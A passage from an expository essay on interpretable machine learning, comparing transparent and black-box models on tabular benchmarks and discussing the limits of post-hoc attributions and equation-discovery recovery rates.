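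Researchers can sometimes measure the noise directly by repeating an experiment with the same inputs. If the less common result turns up 30% of the time, no model can predict the result from those inputs with an error rate below 30%. A black box with a 30% error rate has reached that limit, so a more complex model cannot do better. Researchers have to fit a simple model to find out whether it can also reach the limit.

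A simple model may exist for other reasons even when the data contain no noise. In the knot project, a linear model with one input matched the neural network because the mathematicians had found the right geometric quantity. In the antibiotic search, the laboratory tests contained some noise, but the inputs were atoms and bonds rather than columns with separate meanings, so it is unclear which class of readable models could approximate the good networks.

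River forecasting shows that messy field data are not necessarily noisy enough for a simple model to match a complex one. Rain gauges miss some of the rain, and nobody can observe most of what happens underground. In the British comparison, a neural network still scored 0.87, while a conventional bucket model scored 0.76. The network left 13% of the variation in flow unexplained, so noise can account for at most 13% in a typical basin. The bucket model was therefore missing patterns in the data. Xia's equations later came close to the network's accuracy, but they needed 35 parameters for each catchment.

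## Do transparent models lose accuracy in practice?

Theory can suggest when an accurate simple model is likely to exist, but researchers have to measure how much accuracy they lose by using one. In published comparisons, the loss depends on the data. When the outcome is yes or no and the data are noisy, good transparent models often do as well as tuned black boxes. They tend to lose more when the task is to predict a quantity precisely. Since 2025, new black boxes for tabular data have widened the accuracy gap.

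### Loan defaults

The loan records from the FICO contest have 23 variables about each borrower's credit history. About half of the borrowers defaulted, so a guess is right about half the time. Rudin and colleagues tested seven methods on ten held-out parts of the data, and added a small decision tree and a generalized additive model (GAM):

| Method | Transparent? | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
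| Additive model made of small scores | Yes | 73.8% ± 2.0 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 73.1% ± 2.3 |
| Support vector machine (curved boundary) | No | 72.7% ± 2.3 |
| GAM built from steps | Yes | 72.4% ± 1.2 |
| Boosted trees | No | 72.3% ± 2.4 |
| Neural network with eight layers | No | 72.2% ± 2.2 |
| Support vector machine (linear) | Yes | 72.0% ± 2.9 |
| Single tree with seven leaves | Yes | about 72% |
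| Random forest | No | 69.7% ± 1.7 |

No black box beat logistic regression, and the random forest, which Breiman had graded A+ for prediction, came last. Most of the differences are smaller than the variation between the ten parts, so the exact order means little. The organisers had thought no accurate transparent model existed for these data, so they probably didn't choose the data to favour transparent models.

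Rudin and colleagues say that very similar results hold for many other data sets, and conclude that black boxes are no more accurate than transparent models on problems of this kind. That claim needs testing on data its supporters did not select.

### Fifty-one data sets

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) set up *TabArena*, a public benchmark that other developers can add to. They examined 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, of which 38 involve predicting a category and 13 a quantity. They rejected duplicates, tables made from images, data generated by a formula, and tasks with no real use. They tested most methods with the default and 200 random settings, and also combined the predictions from different settings into an ensemble. Several members of the team had helped to develop methods in the comparison, and one is affiliated with a company that builds black-box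 models for tables. However, the developers of the main transparent method chose its range of settings.

That method is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a boosted GAM that can also include terms for pairs of variables. The benchmark rates methods as chess federations rate players. If one method leads another by d points, its expected chance of winning on a data set is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

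so a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce the leaderboard from the end of October 2026, when it had 99 entries:

| Method | All 51 data sets | 38 with categories | 13 with quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 |
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |

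By these ratings, LightGBM should beat the EBM on 66% of classification data sets and 89% of regression data sets, though the second figure is less certain because it comes from only 13 data sets. The EBM rates above a tuned random forest (1,173), so a modern transparent model usually beats the black box that Breiman used to argue that accuracy requires complexity.

Kumo-Tabular is a tabular foundation model, a large neural network trained in advance, usually on artificial tables. Given a new table, it uses the rows with known outcomes to predict the outcomes of the rest, without further training. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report by the company Neuralk-AI on its own tabular foundation models, describes the same order on the leaderboard of 16 November, with foundation models ahead of tuned tree ensembles. Cheng and colleagues also developed a foundation model, but theirs ranked eleventh,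 so they had no obvious reason to favor the leading models.

Ratings count wins of any size, so Erickson and colleagues also calculate how much lower the best entry's error is than a given method's on each data set, then average the results. In June 2025, the best entry's error was on average 14% lower than the EBM's and 8% lower than LightGBM's. By October 2026, it was 21% and 17% lower. Both methods had fallen behind the foundation models, and the difference between the two was small by comparison. The foundation models' lead is evidence against Rudin's claim that complicated methods make hardly any difference on noisy data, though the claim may still be true of the noisiest tables.

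Some results from 2025 show where transparent models lose accuracy. The figures for the first four data sets are AUCs. An AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen case with the outcome higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The figures for the last three are root-mean-square errors, so lower is better.

| Data set | EBM | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
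| Diabetes | 0.840 ± 0.023 | 0.837 ± 0.025 |
| Customers leaving a company | 0.924 ± 0.011 | 0.920 ± 0.011 |
| Credit card default | 0.784 ± 0.004 | 0.785 ± 0.004 |
| Airline customer satisfaction | 0.986 ± 0.001 | 0.995 ± 0.000 |
| Strength of concrete (megapascals) | 4.37 ± 0.31 | 4.21 ± 0.40 |
| Diamond prices (dollars) | 612 ± 14 | 519 ± 9 |
| Noise from an aerofoil (decibels) | 1.94 ± 0.11 | 1.45 ± 0.11 |

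On diabetes and credit card default, where no method is close to perfect, the EBM and the black-box model are practically equal. Airline satisfaction is much easier to predict, and there the EBM ranks almost three times as many pairs of customers in the wrong order (1.4% against 0.5%). On aerofoil noise, the EBM's error is a third larger than LightGBM's and 80% larger than that of the best foundation model at the time. These results fit the argument that noise helps simple models compete, but seven data sets are too few to establish it.

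The choice of transparent model also matters. A linear model predicted which customers would leave a company with an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.924 for the EBM. A researcher who tried only linear models would wrongly conclude that transparency greatly reduced accuracy on this task.

The leaderboard does not test Rudin's boldest claim, that a single small tree can often match boosted trees, because it includes no optimised sparse trees or scorecards. Its EBM entry may also be harder to read than a GAM printed on a sheet of paper, because it can contain many pair terms and is an average of many fitted models. When the models predict quantities, averaging itself barely affects readability, since the average of several GAMs is another GAM whose curves are the averages of the originals. But if each model uses different pairs, the average contains all of them.

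### Three hundred data sets

Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested another GAM with pair terms on TALENT, a collection of 300 data sets. Without a search for good settings, the model placed 11th of 29 methods for predicting quantities and 7th of 32 for predicting categories. TALENT is larger than TabArena, but its data sets were less carefully chosen. When Erickson and colleagues applied their criteria to a collection of 300 data sets by TALENT's developers, only 39 passed.

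This GAM is transparent only in a loose sense, because it includes a surface for every pair of variables. With 20 variables, a reader would have to inspect 20 curves and 190 surfaces. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that a version with only the curves did worse. Some of the fitted curves also had bends where there were no data.

They also summarise a smaller study by Kruschel and colleagues that directly tested the supposed trade-off. It compared seven kinds of GAM with five black boxes and two older transparent methods on 20 data sets. The GAMs were competitive with the black boxes, which included boosted trees but none of the newest foundation models.

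Other comparisons do find that transparent models are less accurate. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and a GAM 0.900. This means that the black box put 8.3% of pairs of positive and negative cases in the wrong order, compared with 10% for the GAM. Whether a sixth fewer mistakes justifies losing a readable model depends on how serious the mistakes are.

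### How a comparison can favour one side

The setup of a comparison can favor either transparent models or black boxes. With default settings in June 2025, the EBM and LightGBM were nearly tied, with ratings of 1,202 and 1,206. After tuning and averaging, they were rated 1,292 and 1,532, and LightGBM would be expected to win on 80% of data sets. Someone who used only the defaults would conclude that transparency did not reduce accuracy, because they would miss how much more LightGBM gains from tuning. Judging all decision trees by CART, as Rudin says Breiman did, is the opposite mistake, because it underrates transparent models.

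Rudin describes other ways researchers used to produce small improvements for their own methods, such as preparing the data differently for each method or repeating an experiment until it gave the desired result. Researchers can also favour their own methods through their choice of data sets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* criticises comparisons that rely on a few hand-picked examples.

The comparison can also depend on features, the inputs that experts calculate from raw measurements. For example, the noise from an aerofoil depends partly on the sound's frequency multiplied by the thickness of the slow layer of air on the surface, divided by the air speed. A GAM that receives these three measurements separately cannot in general represent a peak in noise at a particular value of that ratio, even with pair terms. An engineer could calculate the ratio first, so that the GAM only has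 to fit a single curve. TabArena adds no such features, which puts simple models at a disadvantage because a flexible model can work out some combinations by itself. But giving expert features only to the simple model would be unfair to the black box, because some of the simple model's accuracy would come from the experts' work. The simple model's inputs might also be hard to understand.

Small test sets make it hard to tell whether a difference in accuracy is real. If a model is right about 72% of the time, its measured accuracy on 1,000 borrowers will typically be off by about 1.4 percentage points. Comparing two models on the same borrowers removes some of this error. If exactly one model is right for 10% of the borrowers, chance typically shifts the measured difference by √(0.1/1,000), or about one point. A one-point difference would mean 10,000 more wrong decisions for a bank that makes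 a million, but a study of this size could easily miss it. Its failure to find a difference therefore does not show that the models are equally accurate.

Benchmarks also give everyone the same fixed table, so they cannot measure the gains Rudin saw from repairing the New York power grid data. TabArena includes only tasks for which a random split into training and test cases is appropriate, but in practice a model may have to work on data from a later year or a different hospital.

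A second public benchmark, BeyondArena, includes tests on later periods and on new groups. It has 44 data sets where the task is to predict a quantity. On these, the ratings that Cheng and colleagues report imply that a tuned linear model would beat a tuned random forest about 32% of the time, compared with about 1% on TabArena's 13 such data sets. Testing on later periods and new groups may have helped the linear model, but BeyondArena's wider tables and more varied inputs may also explain the difference.

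Dimitriadis and colleagues tested changed conditions more directly. In each of 22 data sets, they used a search program to find a connected region whose outcomes were hard to predict from the remaining data. They trained their GAM and LightGBM on the data outside the region and tested them inside it. They measured accuracy by R², the share of variation a model explains, which falls below zero if the model does worse than predicting the average. The GAM's R² fell by less than LightGBM's on 18 of the data sets. Its mean advantage was 0.25, but two data sets account for more than half of the total, and the median was about 0.12.

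This is reasonable evidence that smooth curves predict better across gaps in the data than the flat steps of trees. However, the search program chose most of the regions to be hard for a method that averages the nearest known cases. Trees also predict from nearby cases, so this choice may have put them at a disadvantage.

### Equations and very small networks in science

Scientists often build their own features and care about conditions outside the training data, so results from general benchmarks may not apply to their work. In the British river forecasts described earlier, equations came within 0.01 of the neural networks' score. Researchers have also compared equations with networks directly in studies of clouds.

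Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, wanted to predict how much of each large box in a climate model is covered by cloud. They averaged data from a much more detailed simulation over boxes of that size, then compared existing formulas, neural networks and equations from symbolic regression on a Pareto front.

Their preferred equation has 11 adjustable constants and an R² of 0.94, which they describe as comparable to neural networks. It is the sum of a term for humidity and temperature, a term for how humidity changes with height, and a term for cloud water and ice. It was more accurate than a standard formula for every type of cloud they examined, and it matched the networks where there was plenty of water or ice. After they retuned the models to a reconstruction of real weather, the equation adapted better than the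 other models on the front. A researcher who needed the lowest error on the original simulation might still choose a network, but a climate model has to work in conditions the simulation did not cover.

Beucler, Grundner and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling Machine Learning's Added Value*, use such fronts to find out what a complex model has learned that a simpler one lacks. For clouds, the networks had used the change in humidity with height, which older formulas ignored. Adding it to an equation recovered much of the networks' advantage. For sunlight travelling through the atmosphere, accurate models had to pass information both up and down a column of air, especially when the column contained several layers of cloud. For tropical rain, knowing how storms were grouped improved predictions. Scientists can therefore use a gap in accuracy to learn what a simple model is missing, even if they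 can't close the gap with an equation.

In psychology and neuroscience, the traditional transparent models are often too simple. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) studied six tasks in which animals or people learn from rewards. In a typical task, a subject repeatedly chooses between two options whose chances of a reward change over time. Traditional models assume a rule for how each reward alters the subject's preferences. The researchers instead trained recurrent networks, which carry a few numbers from one choice to the next, to learn the rule from the data.

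Networks with one to four units often predicted individual subjects' choices better than the traditional transparent models and as well as larger black-box networks. With one unit, the network's entire memory is a single number. For a task with two options, a researcher can see the whole learning rule by drawing four curves that show how this number changes after each combination of choice and reward. Networks with more units need more complicated plots, but are still far smaller than ordinary neural networks. In this case, the traditional models were less accurate because researchers had assumed the wrong rules.

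### A language model with named concepts

Language should be a much harder test, since nobody has a readable model that writes good text. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) made only part of a large model readable, the eight-billion-parameter Steerling-8B. The team works at Guide Labs, the company that built the model, so it has a commercial interest in showing that interpretable models lose little accuracy.

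A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and gives each possible word a score, which is a weighted sum of those numbers. Steerling-8B has an extra layer just before this step. The layer expresses h as a sum of named concepts, unnamed concepts and a residual, which holds whatever the concepts leave out. Because the score is a weighted sum, it divides in the same way:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

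The division is exact, so a user can see how much each named concept added to a word's score and change the output by strengthening or suppressing a concept. The names come from software the team built, which labelled more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) with a library of over 33,000 concepts.

The best evidence on whether the concept layer reduces performance comes from smaller models that the team trained with and without it, across a thousandfold range of computation. The layer shifted the curve of performance against computation by a small, fixed amount, and the team found no sign that the penalty grew. Results from these models also predicted the error of Steerling-8B to within 0.11 nats, a difference that changes the typical probability given to the right word by about 12%. The full-sized model is therefore only a loose check, and a slowly growing penalty could have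 gone unnoticed.

Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This comparison is weaker evidence about the concept layer's effect on accuracy, because the models also differed in training data and methods. Steerling-8B might have closed the gap with more training, or an ordinary model trained with the same amount of computation might have scored higher.

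A user can learn more from the division when more of each prediction comes from named concepts. Suppose a word's score of 6 consists of 2 from named concepts, 3 from unnamed ones and 1 from the residual. These parts add up exactly, but the named concepts account for only a third of the score. Madsen and colleagues report that models trained with more computation relied more on concepts and less on the residual. Relying more on concepts makes a model easier to understand only if the concepts are accurately named.

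The step from the input to the concepts is still a black box, as in the concept-bottleneck network for birds. The concept layer has only about 4% of the parameters. A user could see that a concept for "contract law" raised the score of a word, but not how the network recognised contract law in the text.

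## Do explanations match the model, and does the model match nature?

The parts of a word's score in Steerling-8B add up exactly because its developers built the sum into the model. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method, so it can misdescribe the model. Even a correct description of a model can be wrong about nature.

### Early doubts about explanations

People tend to trust a saliency map that marks a bird's head, because they expect the head to matter. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and several colleagues proposed testing such maps by replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers and checking whether the map changes. If it hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned. Some popular methods failed this test. *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer* likewise warns that even untrained networks can produce saliency maps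 that appear meaningful.

A model's owner can also deliberately make explanations misleading, as Dylan Slack and colleagues demonstrated for LIME and SHAP in 2020. Both methods run the model on artificial cases made by altering or mixing real ones. Some of these cases are obviously unreal, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. An owner can build a model that uses race for real applicants and a harmless variable for the artificial ones. Because the explanation depends heavily on the artificial cases, it attributes the model's decisions to the harmless variable.

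Different methods also tend to give widely different results for the same model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies of this, including a 2022 study by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues. Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, since a gradient and a Shapley value measure different things. But a doctor who sees only one of them may not know what it measures.

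### An impossibility theorem

Even an honest owner and a correctly calculated attribution may not tell people what they want to know. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether an attribution can show how a model would respond to a change in one input. They studied methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over the baseline cases.
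- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the share that its own function would get alone.

SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the case.

When a model has only one input, completeness requires that input's attribution to equal the output minus the average baseline output. This can mislead users. Suppose f(x) = x² − x, the case to be explained is x = 1, and the two baseline cases are −0.8 and 0.8. The output at 1 is 0, and the baseline outputs are 1.44 and −0.16, which average 0.64, so the attribution is 0 − 0.64 = −0.64. A user might conclude that raising x would lower the output, but the output is increasing at x = 1. If the model is instead ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, the attribution has the wrong sign about 31% of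 the time. These errors occur because the attribution compares the case with a distant baseline, while the user is asking about small changes near x = 1.

The general theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary continuously around the case and the baseline includes some values outside the range the user is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models is flexible enough to include models that follow any pattern of interest within that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

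Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any rule a user might apply to the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose a rule uses the attribution to decide whether a model's output depends on an input near this case. Sensitivity is the lowest chance that the rule flags a model whose output does depend on the input, and specificity is the lowest chance that it clears a model whose output doesn't. A coin flip achieves 50% on both. If a rule flags every model that depends on the input at least 80% of the time, it also wrongly flags some model that doesn't at least 80% of the time. The proof takes one model of each kind and adjusts their outputs far from the case until both have the same attribution, so no rule based on the attribution can tell them apart.

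This is a worst-case result, and attributions might work better on networks trained on real data. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets. They used attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. However, the image tests treated each pixel as a separate input, and people rarely want to know about a single pixel.

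Bilodeau and colleagues also quote a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as meaning that an entry criterion had no effect. Their theorem doesn't strictly cover yes-or-no criteria, but the inference can be wrong for them too. Suppose a criterion adds 1 to the result when a second criterion is off and subtracts 1 when it is on. Its Shapley value, averaged over the two possible orders of adding the criteria, is zero, even though it changes the result in both cases.

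### Repairs since the theorem

The most direct remedy is to skip the attribution and run the model. Suppose the model's output can't change faster than its input, and a user wants to know whether the output moves by at least 0.01 as an input rises by up to 0.05. If it does, the output must differ from its starting value over at least a fifth of that range. Running the model at eleven random points in the range would then detect a change with a probability of at least 1 − 0.8¹¹, or about 91%. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several inputs change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a similar test for a ten-pixel watermark takes roughly 20,000 runs, which is still practical for most models if the user has access to them.

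Günther and colleagues worked out what else a user must know for an explanation to be useful. They start with all the models that could have produced a given prediction, then remove those that would have had a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original, as measured by how well its members can fit random labels. By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, because the function could bend sharply right next to the input. SHAP values are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth.

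Limits on the model can make these explanations informative. For the earlier function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the output is 3 and the gradient for x₁ is 2. If the user also knows that this gradient changes by at most 1 for each unit of x₁, then raising x₁ by 0.1 must give an output between 3.195 and 3.205. SHAP values likewise become informative for shallow trees. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers either disclose such limits or guarantee an explanation for a whole region around the case. Either would help, but Madsen and colleagues point out that someone given a finished network may be unable to tell how close to linear it is. The result also gives some support to Rudin's position, since the models that are easiest to explain afterwards are often already simple.

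Scientists often average the size of an input's SHAP values over a data set and drop inputs with low averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this can remove an input the model uses. In its example, a model's two inputs always lie on a ring and the output varies with both, yet the first input's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring. This happens because SHAP mixes values from different cases, which produces artificial points off the ring, and the model's outputs there cancel the effect of the first input.

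They propose shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating the SHAP values, so that the average also covers the unusual combinations. They prove that dropping an input with a small average then has little effect on the output. The proof also covers KernelSHAP, the usual approximation, however inaccurate it is. This makes it safe to use SHAP for discarding inputs, which is a common use. The result does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because it only establishes whether a model uses an input at all and not what would happen if a particular patient's blood pressure rose.

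Madsen and colleagues instead change how the model is trained. They call an attribution faithful if it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the input or an internal value, and if the model was trained on changes of that kind. Steerling-8B was trained on text with some words masked, so a user can mask a word to measure its influence without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input. Developers can also train a finished model further with masking, but Madsen and colleagues say the guarantees are then weaker.

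### Reading the network itself

Mechanistic interpretability tries to go beyond attributions by working out how a network's internal units produce its output. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the first one's internal numbers into features that people can name. Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that these features change with the random numbers used to start the autoencoder's training, so they may not be the parts that the first network uses.

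Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain networks completely in this way. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has shifted towards work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why models misbehave. Google DeepMind's team described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

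Recent work on single units is more encouraging. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what each unit of a language model adds to the output and found that a unit added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further, arguing that researchers misread the older evidence against readable units, such as the image unit that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, calls this a working hypothesis. If most units are readable, a full account of the model becomes more plausible, but it would still have to explain how billions of connections work together.

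### Why a faithful explanation can be wrong about nature

Oh and Jin set these difficulties aside and suppose that the explanation is perfect. They distinguish two checks: whether the model's outputs match what happens in nature (reliability) and whether the explanation matches the model (faithfulness). Neither check uses information about how nature produces those outcomes, so neither can show that the model works the way nature does.

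Two duplicate inputs are enough to show the problem. Suppose a bacterium always makes two proteins in equal amounts, x₁ and x₂, and a biologist wants to know how they affect the speed of a reaction. When both amounts are 3, the speed is 6. One model predicts the speed as 2x₁ and another as x₁ + x₂. They agree on every bacterium in the data, however many the biologist collects. Their attributions, measured from a baseline of zero, are both exactly faithful:

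| Model | Speed when x₁ = x₂ = 3 | Attribution to x₁ and x₂ | Predicted speed if x₂ is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 6 | (6, 0) | 6 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 6 | (3, 3) | 3 |

The biologist who trains the first model will credit one protein, and the biologist who trains the second will credit both. At most one is right, and perhaps neither is, since 2x₂ fits the data equally well. Both models are completely transparent, so reading them directly instead of explaining them post hoc would not show whether either biologist is right.

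Oh and Jin's first example is a mistake that better testing can catch. Several networks learned to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. They did well on images held back from training but lost about half their performance at new hospitals. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the edges of the image and on the markers that label a patient's left and right sides. The maps were right, because swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, which used different markers.

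Patients' positioning for the X-ray is a harder case, because it had the same relation to the diagnosis in both of the study's data sets. If that relation held at every hospital, a network could rely on position instead of the lungs and pass every test. The data would not include a sick patient positioned like a healthy one, which is the case that would expose the network's reliance on position. Researchers would have to suspect position before they knew to alter an image or find a ward that positions everyone the same way.

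Finally, Oh and Jin imagine a model that is right for every possible input. Even this model may reach its answers differently from nature. For example, one network could compute xy by multiplying x and y, and another by evaluating [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4. Their outputs would always be the same, but a faithful explanation of the second network would describe sums, differences and squares that may correspond to nothing in the system under study.

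One reply is to build known causes into the model, so that its structure has to match nature's. Oh and Jin accept that this can work, but they point out that the knowledge then comes from the modeller, not from the explanation. The match is also guaranteed only for the features that are constrained. A hybrid river model that conserves water matches nature in that respect by design, but this doesn't show whether the rest of its structure does.

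### Explanations as candidates for experiment

Defenders of post-hoc explanation can accept all of this and still find explanations useful. The two attributions in the protein example suggest deleting the gene for the second protein and measuring the speed again. Oh and Jin agree that explanations can supply possible mechanisms to investigate, but add that a faithful description of a model doesn't become a serious hypothesis by itself. Somebody has to connect it to existing theory, compare it with other evidence or find a way to test it, as the teams behind the knot theorem and the antibiotics did.

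Oh and Jin's argument is convincing, but few scientists would openly defend the view it opposes. Oh and Jin themselves say that a scientist would not normally claim a mechanism from an attribution alone. Practice is less careful than this suggests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list studies in biology, medicine and other sciences that rank inputs by their average SHAP values, and they report that scientists typically use such rankings to select inputs and interpret their importance. When a ranking goes straight into a paper's conclusions, it is treated as a finding without first being tested as a hypothesis.

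Retraining the model is an easy first test of such a ranking. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can be at once faithful to each model, stable under retraining and free of ties. For example, if one good model relies more on income and another relies more on debt, a faithful ranking must put income first for one and debt first for the other, so it changes with the model unless it allows a tie. In their survey of 77 public data sets, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way.

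Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which cut the rate of reversals to below 1%. They also recommend reporting a tie when the averages don't show which of two inputs matters more. More data can help too. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) compared SHAP values from models of similar accuracy on five data sets. The values became more consistent across models as the number of cases grew, but varied widely with fewer than 128 cases.

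Agreement between models still isn't evidence about nature. Averaging 2x₁ and 2x₂ gives each protein a stable share of 3, which makes both seem to matter even if only the first does. Twenty-five X-ray networks could likewise agree because they all rely on the patient's position.

### When built-in explanations fail

Models that are only partly transparent can also mislead people. A concept-bottleneck network predicts named concepts and then uses them to predict the answer, but a concept can carry more information than its name suggests, which is called concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept named "sports" that also contains information about gender. The attribution would correctly describe how changing the concept's value alters the prediction, but a user would wrongly attribute the whole effect to sports.

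Leakage can happen because concept scores are usually not just yes or no. Suppose the bird network gives "brown wings" a score of 0.90 for one species and 0.95 for another. A birdwatcher reads both as brown, but the next step can use the difference to tell the species apart. If the birdwatcher corrects a score to 1, the hidden information is lost and the prediction may change for no visible reason. Rounding the scores to yes or no would prevent this kind of leakage but would probably reduce accuracy.

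Prototype networks have a similar weakness, because they show which parts of two photographs matched but not why. A user may think two sparrow throats matched because of their colour when the network matched them on texture or lighting.

Biology-inspired networks are a better-documented case. Each unit is named after a gene or biological pathway, and the connections between units follow known relations between genes and pathways. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) examined one such network, P-NET, in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*. P-NET has units for 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways, and was trained on data from 1,013 prostate cancer patients to predict whether the cancer had spread. Its developers had ranked the units by importance and interpreted the highest-ranked ones.

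Esser-Skala and Fortelny retrained P-NET 50 times, changing only the random starting weights. Accuracy stayed about the same. Many importance scores did too, but a significant number did not, and in two layers the unit that had ranked first in the published network typically came second. Another model, DTox, was much less stable. The correlation between scores from pairs of training runs ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, so one run could almost reverse another's ranking. Esser-Skala and Fortelny also reviewed 25 biology-inspired models and found only one that had been trained more than once to check for this instability.

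Some scores were stable for the wrong reason. When the researchers shuffled the patients' outcomes, leaving nothing real to learn, P-NET still gave high scores to the same units in each run. These units tended to have many paths running through them. Biologists have studied some genes far more than others, so a unit can score highly because of what is in the database rather than what is in the patients' data.

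To correct for this, Esser-Skala and Fortelny compared each unit's score with its score on shuffled outcomes. The androgen receptor gene, which plays a well-known part in prostate cancer, stayed important. TP53, a gene involved in many cancers, scored lower than it had on shuffled data, so its high original score was no evidence that it matters, though it may still be relevant. They also trained P-NET on four types of cancer. Correlations between the cancers' scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 before the correction and from −0.02 to 0.47 after it. They take this as a sign that the corrected scores are more specific to each disease, though the correction could also have removed signals of biology that the cancers share.

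The parts of P-NET are named by design, but their importance scores come from DeepLIFT, a post-hoc feature attribution method. A short rule list or scorecard can be read directly, without a separate attribution step. It can still attribute an effect to the wrong one of two correlated variables, as the protein models did, and only an experiment or outside knowledge can correct that error.

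## How often does equation search recover the right law?

An equation, like the two protein models, can fit every measurement and still be wrong. To measure how often this happens, researchers generate data from a known law, give a search program only the data, and compare the formula it returns with the law. Published recovery rates range from zero to above 90%, partly because methods have improved. The rates also depend on what counts as recovery and on whether a language model had already learned the law in training.

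### What counts as recovery

Numerical fit, usually measured by R², is the easiest criterion to score and the most forgiving. The formula T = L + 0.92 from the pendulum search explains 97% of the variation in the period, although it is physically meaningless. A stricter score uses the worst prediction. For a 10-centimetre string, the formula gives a period of 1.02 seconds instead of 0.63, an error of 61%, which would exceed any reasonable limit.

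Symbolic scoring compares the formulas themselves. The scoring program has to simplify them first, because 2.01√L and 2.01L/√L are the same function. Some tests then ignore the constants, so 3√L would count as correct for the pendulum. Symbolic scoring can also be harsh, since 2.01√L + 0.0001L would count as wrong even though the extra term adds only 0.2 milliseconds for a 2-metre string.

Researchers can also test a formula on data from outside the range used to find it. Suppose a student times a pendulum with a rigid rod for swings of up to 30 degrees from vertical. If T₀ is the period for very small swings and θ is the largest angle, a search might return either of these:

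T = T₀(1 + θ²/16)

T = T₀ / √cos(θ/2)

At 30 degrees, both formulas are within 0.03% of the true period, or about half a millisecond for a two-second pendulum, which is too small an error for the student's stopwatch to detect. At 170 degrees, the first formula makes the period 55% longer than T₀ and the second makes it 239% longer, while the true period is 144% longer.

Wrong formulas that fit the data well are common. Over a short range, many smooth curves can have nearly the same values, and measurement errors hide the small differences between them. A search program also tries so many formulas that it is likely to find some wrong ones that fit well.

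### Textbook formulas

The best-known public comparison of search methods is Cava Lab's *SRBench*, from 2021. It has one part with data from known formulas, where the organisers can check whether a method recovers the formula, and another with data that has no known formula. The 2025 edition covers 25 methods.

The known formulas include 119 equations from physics, named after Richard Feynman's lectures. Yao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SymbolicLM*, ran many methods on them. In the last column of this table, a formula passes if its largest relative error on the test data is within a set limit:

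| Method | Type | R² | Formulas that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Neural network | 0.968 | 33.1% |
| SymbolicLM | Language model trained on equations | 0.957 | 64.7% |
| PySR | Genetic programming | 0.955 | 63.9% |
| GP-GOMEA | Genetic programming | 0.602 | 40.3% |

SNIP has the highest R² but passes only about half as often as PySR. GP-GOMEA has by far the lowest R² of the four methods but still passes more often than SNIP, perhaps because it tends to either find a formula or miss badly. R² would therefore be a poor basis for choosing a method to find laws.

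SymbolicLM is a language model that Yao and colleagues trained on more than 160,000 artificial equations, with rewards for the right structure, consistent units and a good fit. It passed on 77 equations here, one more than PySR. The pass rate is based only on the formulas' outputs, though Yao and colleagues describe it as a measure of symbolic recovery. They also report that SymbolicLM found the exact structure, ignoring most constants, for 69 of the equations (57.98%). If both figures come from the same run, at least eight of the 77 formulas that passed had the wrong structure.

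### Laws that a language model may already know

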